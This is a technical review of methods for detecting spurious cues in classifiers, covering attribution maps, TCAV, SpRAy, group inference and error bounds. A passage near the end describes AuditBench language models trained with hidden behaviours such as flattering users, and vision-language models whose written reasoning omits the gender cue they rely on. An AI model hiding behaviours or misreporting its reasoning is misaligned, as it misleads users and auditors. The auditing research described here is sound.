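Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, used attribution maps in a safety argument for a network that inspects X-ray images of welds. ALARP is a British regulatory principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. The network classifies each weld as sound or as having cracking, porosity or lack of penetration (missing weld metal). It was right on 231 of 246 test images, including all 60 with lack of penetration.

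Di Francesco and colleagues computed a gradient map and a Grad-CAM map for one of these 60 images. Both maps highlighted the dark horizontal line where the metal was missing. The researchers count this as evidence that the network's decision process is valid, and write that a mismatch would have called for a risk assessment. They also changed the image step by step until the network classified the weld as sound, and some of the changes fell on the same dark line.

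Both attribution methods had passed the randomisation tests. The maps are reasonable evidence that the network responds to the defect in this image, but much weaker evidence that it responds to nothing else. The researchers did not name a suspect cue or compare the maps with those of another network, and a single correctly classified image may not be typical. Maps of the nine defective welds that the network classified as sound would be more informative.

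An auditor could also miss a cue spread over the whole image. Suppose films with this defect are slightly darker overall, and the line covers 500 pixels of a 224-by-224 image with an attribution of 10 each. If each of the other 49,676 pixels has an attribution of 0.2, the line will be 50 times as bright on the map, but the rest of the image will have twice as much attribution in total. Di Francesco and colleagues do not depend on the maps alone, however. They compare automated and manual inspection using the network's error rates and the costs of repairs and failures.

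The second case included a comparison between networks. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes research by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University, published in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026. Their networks used X-ray diffraction images to estimate how much of a titanium alloy was in each of two crystal forms, alpha and beta. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing peaks called Bragg reflections that carry the information about the crystals' structure.

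Two networks first learned from ordinary photographs, and one also trained on simulated diffraction images. Researchers then trained each on only 250 real images. Both were accurate in conventional tests, but according to Radar Digital, attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network trained without simulated images was using background texture and pixel noise, while the other concentrated on the Bragg reflections.

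These maps are easier to judge than most because researchers can calculate where the reflections of a known crystal should appear and mark the legitimate region before looking at any map. The robustness tests also provide evidence about what the networks used, and that evidence does not depend on the maps. Both kinds of evidence point to reliance on noise in both networks, which makes the case stronger than it would be from maps alone.

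## Whether attribution reveals a cue nobody has named

The audit described above starts from a marked region. If nobody suspects the hospital tag, nobody will mark it, and someone has to look through the attribution maps for anything odd. This can work only if the maps of a model that relies on the cue look different from a normal model's, and the person recognises the difference without knowing what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested both conditions, using the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on a cue.

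### Planted tags, stripes and blur

The researchers added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The networks sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised ten breeds of dog. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty.

Since the researchers knew what each network relied on, they also knew what a perfect map would look like. For a network that relies on the tag and an image that contains it, all the attribution should fall on the tag. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and defined three measures:

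- **Detection of a known cue:** how closely a reliant network's maps match the perfect map on images with the cue. High values are good.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the maps of reliant and normal networks are on images without the cue. If they are very similar, an evaluator who has only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** how closely a normal network's maps match those of a reliant network, or the perfect map for reliance, on images with the cue. High values mean that an evaluator would suspect a network that does not use the cue.

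These are the results for the tag on bone-age images:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network and perfect map, with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and perfect map, with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal network, with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reliant and normal network, without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

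The first row is encouraging for an evaluator who already suspects the tag. The second row shows a false alarm. Adding the tag hardly ever changes these networks' predictions, so their maps should not resemble a map that shows only the tag. Yet the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61, and Adebayo and colleagues call values of 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. An evaluator who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound network.

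The results were even worse for the dog photographs. Similarity to the perfect map for reliance was 0.71 to 0.88 for reliant networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. With plain gradients, the normal networks scored higher than the reliant ones.

The last row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of images without the tag do not reveal the problem, but similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But maps from two normal networks with different random starting weights may differ as much, and an evaluator would need that comparison to know whether a difference is a sign of the problem.

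Even for networks that relied on the blurred background, attribution maps had a similarity to the perfect map of only 0.13 to 0.21 on bone-age images, and at most 0.35 on any task. The maps therefore failed to show reliance on blur even to someone who knew about the blur.

### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not score pixels. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, which the user supplies as a set of example images. It trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to separate these examples from other images, then checks whether moving the activations in the concept's direction raises the class score.

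TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those cues as concepts, and it raised no false alarms for normal networks. It did not detect reliance on the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between networks that relied on a spurious cue and normal ones, so an evaluator who had not thought of the tag would have missed the reliance on it.

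The other method ranks training images by their influence on the network's loss for a test image. When the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the network relied on the cue than if it didn't. But the evaluator has to choose a test image with the cue and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common. One common quality check, the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, gave false reassurance. A higher share normally counts as a good sign, but the share rose in networks that relied on the cue.

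### Two hundred people judging a dog classifier

In a separate study, 200 participants judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

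| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When participants were not warned, no group reliably rejected the model that relied on the spurious feature. All three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Participants shown influential images also gave the normal model a 3, so their lower rating does not show that they had detected a problem. SmoothGrad and TCAV did produce a one-point difference between the models, but a safety reviewer who gave the reliant model a 3 would still be undecided about it and would not have found the fault.

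After a warning, only participants who were given TCAV scores rejected the model that relied on the spurious cue. The SmoothGrad group still rated it 3, although the stripes or tag should have been easy to see in the maps.

The study provides little evidence about how specialists would do on images from their own field. About a quarter of the participants were unfamiliar with machine learning, and only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners. A radiologist may be quicker to see that a highlighted corner has no medical meaning.

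### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to these similarity measures. They made artificial maps of simple shapes, some perfect and some pure noise. On the measure for detecting a known cue, perfect maps scored 1.000 and noise 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the scores were 0.991 and 0.996. In this setting, similarity hardly distinguished perfect maps from noise. The problem is probably smaller for X-rays and photographs, since Adebayo and colleagues found similarities below 0.005 between unrelated natural images.

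Cardozo and colleagues asked instead whether explanations contain any information about reliance, even if people cannot see it. For each planted cue, they took these steps:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on the cue and 100 that do not.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

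The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means that it did no better than guessing. The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole image in one class. With Integrated Gradients, the scores were:

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
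|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The most surprising columns are those for other classes, whose images neither contain the cue nor belong to the class it accompanied in training. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3dshapes maps that would help a person, yet the classifier was almost always right. Accuracy was also above 50% with influential training images and with a concept-based method, though it was usually lowest with the concept-based method.

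The results show that people looking through attribution maps can miss information the maps contain, but an evaluator cannot easily use the method on a new model. The classifier needs reference networks that rely on the cue, so someone has to name the cue and plant it in their training data. Each cue also had its own classifier, so the scores do not show whether one trained on squares would recognise reliance on stripes. The classifiers may also have detected something other than reliance, because the two kinds of network learned from different training data and any other lasting effect of that difference would have helped tell them apart.

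### Maps highlight what stands out

In 2019, researchers found that attribution maps for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class. This became a well-known example of using maps to find an unsuspected cue. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps would highlight a watermark even if the network did not rely on it.

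Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three training sets. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on no images in the third. The AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, which shows that they relied on it. Networks trained on the second set had an AUC of about 0.89 whether or not the watermark predicted the class.

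The researchers then divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. A value of 1 means that the area gets no more than its share. Averaged over cats and dogs, the values for Integrated Gradients were:

| Watermark in the training data | Test images with it | Same images without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs (reliant) | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| Equally on cats and dogs | 1.68 | 1.04 |
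| None | 2.38 | 1.19 |

The watermark stood out in the attribution maps of all three kinds of network. Across five attribution methods, its presence in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation between the first two kinds, while whether it had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%.

The high value in the last row is partly justified, because the watermark apparently disrupted networks that had never seen it. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on test images where half of each class had the watermark. The networks trained with the watermark equally common in both classes are the better comparison, and their maps differed only slightly from those of networks that relied on it.

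Clark and colleagues then reversed the number coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures were the same, but in the first two kinds of network, Integrated Gradients now gave the watermark's area less attribution with the watermark than without it. This fits the earlier baseline problem, in which the method gives no attribution to a pixel that matches the baseline. The study used one type of network and default settings and omitted Grad-CAM, so other combinations of network, settings and method may do better.

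A highlighted watermark can still be a useful lead, because an evaluator who notices it can run a cue-change test. A false lead results only in an unnecessary test. Accepting or rejecting a model based on the attribution map alone is much riskier.

### How much a clean map is worth

In a safety case, a developer is more likely to argue from the absence of leads: experts looked at the maps and saw nothing suspicious, so the model does not use a spurious cue. The strength of this argument depends on how often clean maps occur with and without reliance:

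$$\frac{P(\text{reliant}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{not reliant}\mid\text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{reliant})}{P(\text{not reliant})}\times\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{reliant})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{not reliant})}$$

If the last fraction is 1, a clean map is no evidence. Clark and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for images without the watermark. Suppose an evaluator calls a map suspicious if the area where the watermark usually appears gets more than 1.3 times its share of attribution. Given their reported averages and standard errors, and assuming a normal distribution, about 84% of maps from reliant networks would be clean, compared with 92% for networks trained with the watermark equally on both classes.

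The fraction is therefore about 0.92. An evaluator who thought reliance was 50% likely should lower that to 48% after seeing a clean map. Only 70% of maps from networks that had never seen the watermark would be clean, so compared with those networks, a clean map would make reliance slightly more likely. Averaging over hundreds of images could distinguish 1.11 from 1.04, but someone who has not thought of the watermark has no reason to measure that area and does not know what value to expect.

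Attribution maps of images without the cue can be more informative when the cue is very strong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to tell cars from cats using a training set in which every car image had a small white square in the top-left corner. On test images without the square, Grad-CAM maps still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and saliency maps did so 56% of the time. This makes sense because every training image with an empty corner showed a cat. An evaluator might well wonder why an empty corner mattered.

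If a normal network's maps peak elsewhere on 95% of images, a clean Grad-CAM map would lower the probability of reliance from 50% to about 8%, and a clean saliency map to about 32%. These figures are optimistic for most systems because few real cues predict the label perfectly from a fixed position.

Ten clean maps from one network are weaker evidence than ten independent checks would be, because whatever hides the cue in one map may hide it in the others. The evaluator may also never look at an image that contains the cue. If 2% of images contain it, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none. A sample needs 149 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

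*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses the problem of rare cues by automatically dividing each image into meaningful regions and summarising the attribution maps by region over many images. In tests on two datasets, this revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. Such methods depend on the cue being a separate region. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation on their own images, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of them and did not work for stripes or blur.

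People cannot see some cues even when they look at the right region. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features that reveal it. They propose a numerical audit that locates candidate shortcut regions without visual inspection. Someone still has to decide whether what the network uses in those regions is relevant to the task.

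A developer who wants to cite clean attribution maps as evidence can measure how informative they are by training some copies of the model with planted cues and some without. Evaluators then judge the maps without knowing which copies are which. If the evaluators flag 12 of 20 reliant copies and 5 of 20 normal ones, clean results occur in 40% of reliant cases and 75% of normal ones. A clean result would then lower a prior probability of reliance of 50% to about 35%. This estimate applies only to cues about as visible as the planted ones.

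### Language and vision-language models

For language models, attribution methods can score words instead of pixels. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of such methods on hate-speech detection. They listed words that identify race, gender or religion, measured the attribution on these words, and compared it with how much the prediction changed when they swapped one group for another. The best methods were good at flagging individual biased predictions, but attribution was unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Because the researchers supplied the list of suspect words, the study did not test whether attribution can reveal a cue nobody has named.

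In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied cues that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function returns in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, which showed that the model had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

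The researchers then gave another model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that interpret the target model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, and this held for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs often included both the cue and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

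This task is easier than finding an unnamed cue, because the proposed edit already names the cue. The result shows that the tools added nothing to careful reading. They may still contain useful information, since the predictor may have been able to infer much of it from the conversation.

Such tools have done better, though not consistently, in tests with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped an auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs. Its success also varied greatly with how the developers had trained the behaviour into the model.

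In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found a similar dependence in medical models they had trained to use a patient's gender, age or race as a shortcut. One model, for example, favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. An auditing agent's success at finding the bias varied with how well training had preserved the model's other abilities and natural style. A detection rate for planted cues may therefore not carry over to cues a model learns in ordinary training.

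Many newer models also write out their reasoning, which an evaluator might read for signs of a spurious cue. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested this with vision-language models on Waterbirds and CelebA. All the models often wrote that they had used the surroundings to classify a bird. None wrote that it had used gender to judge hair colour, although many mentioned gender in their reasoning. Their accuracy nevertheless depended on whether gender and hair colour matched in the usual way. The researchers suggest that models acknowledge a cue when using it seems reasonable. If so, written reasoning is least informative about the cues that are hardest to justify. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

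A different approach is to generate candidate cues automatically, then filter and test them. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose edits of sentence pairs appeared earlier, showed a language model batches of training texts without the labels and asked it to propose surface patterns, each written as a short program. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another. Before making the edits, they checked whether the classifier favoured the predicted label even when that label was wrong.

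This procedure found the well-known cues of negation and word overlap without anyone naming them for the task, but researchers had written about both for years, so the language model may have reproduced them from its training data. The language model can also propose only patterns that it can write as a program, which is much easier for words than for a blurred background. The procedure's advantage over inspecting maps is that a pattern counts against the model being tested only if a cue-change test confirms that this model relies on it.

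## Evaluating groups without group labels

Every group score discussed so far needs a group label for each test example. An evaluator may lack these labels because nobody recorded a suspected cue, or because nobody has thought of the cue. In the first case, the main obstacle is the cost of annotation. In the second, the evaluator has to infer groups from a model's behaviour or rely on guarantees that hold for any group.

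### A known cue that nobody recorded

If a collection of bird photographs doesn't record the backgrounds, people can label the backgrounds by looking at the images. Most of this work goes into the common groups. If 5% of the waterbirds are on land, annotators have to look at about 1,180 waterbirds to find the 59 needed for a test of 95% accuracy that allows no errors.

The evaluator can shorten the search for rare-group images by annotating a few hundred images and training a network on them to recognise the background. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 waterbirds are on land, and the network flags 900 of these along with 950 waterbirds on water. Almost half of the flagged images belong to the rare group, so annotators need to check only about 120 to find about 60 from that group. However, the 100 images that the network missed may have unclear backgrounds, and the model under test may behave differently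 on them. The evaluator should therefore annotate a random sample of the unflagged images too.

People should still confirm every group label in the final test set, but predicted labels can be good enough for training. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes *Spread Spurious Attribute*, which trains one network on a small labelled set to predict groups, then trains the final model on the predicted groups with group DRO.

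### Inferring groups when the cue is unknown

A model that relies on a cue should behave differently on examples that break the correlation between the cue and the label. Most methods for inferring groups look for this difference in the model's errors, internal features or attribution maps.

In *Just Train Twice* (2021), a developer trains a first model in the standard way, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. The developer has to stop training the first model early or regularise it, because otherwise it may get every training example right.

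Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how many of these errors come from the rare groups. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which the cue matches the label, and suppose the model's prediction follows the cue with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The share of its errors that come from mismatched examples is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

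With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, mismatched examples make up 72% of the first model's errors, although they are only 5% of the data. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, their share of the errors falls to 17%. Errors therefore identify the rare groups well only if the first model relies almost entirely on the cue. Otherwise, many errors will be ordinary hard images or images with wrong labels.

Garg and colleagues apply the same idea repeatedly. Their network splits each class into an "easy" branch for the training examples it gets right and a "hard" branch for those it gets wrong, and can then split each branch again. For a new image, the network outputs both a class and a branch. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water in Waterbirds and 73% of the blond men in CelebA.

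GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the internal features of a trained network, assuming that each hidden subclass forms its own cluster. It then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. These clusters may reflect species or pose instead of a spurious cue.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, also use internal features, but they flag examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. In their simplified model, the relevant feature has strength 1 and the cue has strength $B$. The flagged examples are exactly the mismatched ones if

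$$(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$$

When the cue matches the label in 95% of examples, it only has to be slightly stronger than the relevant feature ($B > 1.05$). At 75%, $B$ has to exceed 1.41. If the cue is too weak, the method flags nothing and skips the class. An evaluator should not conclude that a skipped class has no spurious cue, because a weaker cue could still decide the prediction when the bird is hard to see.

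Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters attribution maps, so that a person can review a few clusters instead of thousands of maps:

1. Compute an attribution map $h_i$ for every image.
2. Measure how similar each map is to its nearest neighbours, for example with $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Use the similarities to place each map as a point in a space with few dimensions, so that similar maps lie close together. The coordinates are eigenvectors of the matrix $I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ holds the similarities and $D$ holds each map's total similarity on its diagonal.
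4. Cluster the points, and have someone who knows the subject judge whether each cluster reflects a legitimate way of reaching the answer.

The last step requires a person because the clusters have no names.

### Blurring the training images

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, inferred groups from a fully trained network, which avoids having to decide when to stop training a first model. Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image by a fixed amount and flagged those whose predicted class changed. The reasoning is that a network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as water means waterbird, and memorises the exceptions one by one, so blurring should be more likely to change its predictions for the exceptions.

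Kumar divided each class into flagged and unflagged images, giving four inferred groups, and then retrained the network while sampling equally from these groups. For comparison, another network used the true groups.

| Group | Flagged | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, inferred groups | Accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
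| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared to 85.8% with true labels. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only 3.2 points instead of 11.9. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a rare group.

Sampling equally from the inferred groups also balances the classes, which could improve accuracy on waterbirds against any background. Kumar did not test class balancing alone, but when Yang and colleagues did, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 70–72%, so class balancing probably explains little of Kumar's gain.

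A bigger uncertainty is whether the method works for other cues. A strong blur removes the details of a bird but leaves the colours of a lake or forest, so the network may rely on the background. If the cue were a small hospital tag, the blur might erase the tag instead, and the flagged images could be the ones where the tag matched the diagnosis. Kumar tested one dataset with one run and one amount of blur.

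### How group labels come back in

Methods that infer groups have settings, such as when to stop training the first model and how much weight to give the examples it misclassifies. Developers usually choose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, even though the methods are meant to work without such labels.

Having group labels in the validation data can make a large difference. Garg and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds for *Just Train Twice* with those labels. Without group labels in the training or validation data, Yang and colleagues measured 71.2%, only two points above standard training. On CelebA the method scored 48.3%, nine points below standard training. Averaged over 12 datasets, the method and standard training were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.9%. The two Waterbirds figures come from different experiments, so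 missing labels may not explain the whole difference. Even 71.2% may be optimistic for a new system, because backgrounds are evenly split in the Waterbirds validation set, and a developer who didn't know the spurious cue could not arrange such a split.

Inferred groups are even less suitable for scoring. If an evaluator defines a group as the examples a model got wrong, that model's accuracy on the group is zero, however good the model is. Groups inferred from another model avoid this problem but still mix the true groups. At Kumar's flagging rates, the flagged waterbirds would be about 37 on water and 39 on land. If a model is right on 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land, its accuracy on the flagged ones would be 77%, well above its true worst-group accuracy. The measured accuracy could also be below 60% if the flagged images are unusually hard.

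A better use for inferred groups is to help someone identify the cue. In Kumar's experiment, about half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, compared with less than 2% of the unflagged ones. A person comparing the two sets might well notice this, and could then annotate the backgrounds and measure the model's accuracy on the true groups.

### SpRAy with very small groups

Published tests of these methods often use datasets with hundreds of examples in each rare group. Delzer and Bender made the task more realistic for medicine by using only 800 training images and 200 validation images in most of their experiments. The cue matched the label in 98% of the images in at least one class, so each rare group had eight training images and two validation images.

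With two images, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In one task, the networks had to detect breast cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals, and the cue was the colour cast of the images. One network had a validation accuracy of 99% overall and 75% when averaged over the four groups. But on a large balanced test set, its average over the groups was 55.3%, and its accuracy in the worst group was 9.2%.

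The researchers also corrected their networks twice, once with true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They could obtain usable SpRAy labels for only five of nine datasets. The following table covers the groups in which the cue and the label did not match in the usual way:

| Task and cue | True group sizes | Sizes according to SpRAy | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
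| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Breast cancer metastases; colour cast (cue unbalanced in one class) | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |
| Blond hair; gender | 10 and 10 | No usable labels | – |

The last column gives the share of images that belong to the group SpRAy put them in. Its labels were reliable only for background brightness, the simplest cue.

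Wrong group labels could make a model worse. In the breast cancer experiment in the table, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with true labels but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy labels. Some of the variation came from choosing models using two validation images. For the squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet one correction method had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% with SpRAy labels and 53.6% with true ones.

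SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the intended one. In one version of the tissue data, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear only in one class, and it grouped the blond-hair images by background colour. These could be real spurious cues, which an evaluator would want to know about. But someone who removed the black bar might think the problem was solved while the network still relied on the colour cast.

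Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They already knew the spurious cues, and they doubt that someone who didn't know them could have reproduced their results.

### Choosing a model without group labels

A developer who cannot compute worst-group accuracy needs another rule for choosing between models. Yang and colleagues compared several rules on six datasets, measuring how far the chosen model's worst-group accuracy fell below the best available. The average shortfall was 15.0 points when choosing by overall accuracy, but only 1.8 points when choosing by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the classes. The worst-class rule's largest average shortfall on any dataset was 5.0 points, on CelebA.

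The rule needs only the ordinary labels, and it works well when the worst group belongs to a class that is hard or rare overall. It can fail when a cue affects every class equally. Suppose the cue matches the label in 95% of the examples of each class, and the developer has two models:

| | Matching groups | Mismatched groups | Accuracy in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 40% | 96.1% |
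| Model B | 95% | 90% | 94.8% |

Model A has the higher worst-class accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 50 points lower. Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy is still a sensible default, but the score is not a substitute for worst-group accuracy in a safety case.

Garg and colleagues use the branches of their network for a similar purpose. Their "pseudo worst-group accuracy" is the lowest validation accuracy among the branches to which the network assigns images. They report that it closely tracked true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. However, the network predicts the same class for every image in a branch, so a branch's accuracy is a precision. If the network puts 3,500 landbirds and 30 of 50 waterbirds on land into the "landbird, easy" branch, the branch's accuracy is 99.2%, although the network correctly classifies at most 40% of the waterbirds on land.

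Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Delzer and Bender also tested, needs no groups. A generator changes each image slightly until the model's prediction changes, and an expert judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the prediction changes to "smiling" but the edit only made the watermark bolder, the edit has exposed a spurious cue. The selection score, called feedback accuracy, is the share of edits for which the expert agrees with the new prediction.

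This method had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but on one version of the tissue data it did not improve the average and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The expert in these experiments was a network trained on group-balanced data, which a developer would not have. A human expert could replace the network but would have to judge four edits for each image. The score covers only the cues that the generator can change.

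### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

A hospital may have many of its own X-rays but no diagnoses to check a model against. Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy from its outputs on such unlabelled data. One of them, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold using labelled data from the original source. The predicted accuracy on the new data is then the share of predictions with confidence above that threshold.

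In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared the predicted ranking of the models with the true one. They called a method effective if the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one, exceeded 0.7.

| Test data | Effective methods (of 10) | Average rank correlation | Average thresholded confidence |
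|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++, objects in new contexts | 9 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 1 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| CheXpert, women with disease on chest X-rays | 1 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

The methods did well on NICO++, where spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty, and failed on the three datasets whose test images came from a group on which models were known to do badly. One method ranked the Waterbirds models in nearly reverse order, with a correlation of −0.96. The only method that worked on Waterbirds had a correlation of −0.75 on CheXpert, so its success on Waterbirds would have been a poor reason to trust it on CheXpert.

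Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women can be very confident that a blond man is not blond, and a method based on confidence will treat this wrong prediction as probably correct. To check this explanation, they divided a collection of photographs and drawings by object category, which creates subgroups without a strong spurious correlation. Five of the methods then had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. High confidence on unlabelled data is therefore poor evidence of accuracy when the developer is worried about a spurious cue.

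### What average error guarantees

With labelled test data but no groups, an evaluator can still put a limit on the error of every group above a given size. Let $e$ be the average error, $p$ the group's share of the test distribution, $r$ the group's error and $r'$ the error on everything else. Then

$$e = p\,r + (1-p)\,r' \geq p\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \leq \frac{e}{p}$$

If a model's average error rate is 2%, all of its errors may fall in one group. That group's error rate could then be as high as 20% if it makes up 10% of the data, or 100% if it makes up 2%.

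To guarantee at most 10% error in every group with a share of at least 1%, the average error must be no more than $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.1\%$. The zero-error formula used for group accuracy gives the number of test cases needed to establish this at 95% confidence:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} = 2{,}994.2$$

The model therefore has to get 2,995 independent test cases right without a single error. Lower standards need less data but guarantee much less:

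| Average error | Error-free cases needed | Limit for a 10% group | Limit for a 2% group | Limit for a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the evaluator could recognise the members of a 1% group, 29 error-free cases from that group would establish the same 10% limit. Finding 29 members in a random sample would take about 2,900 cases, so both approaches need a similar number of images. Without group labels, errors outside the group also count against the model, because the evaluator cannot tell which errors belong to the group. But the resulting guarantee covers all sufficiently large groups at once, including those nobody has thought of, and needs no correction for the number of groups.

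When some errors are acceptable, the evaluator can replace $e$ with the upper confidence limit for the average error rate. With 20 errors in 10,000 cases, this limit is about 0.29% at 95% confidence, so the error rate is at most 2.9% in a group that makes up 10% of cases and at most 29% in a group that makes up 1%.

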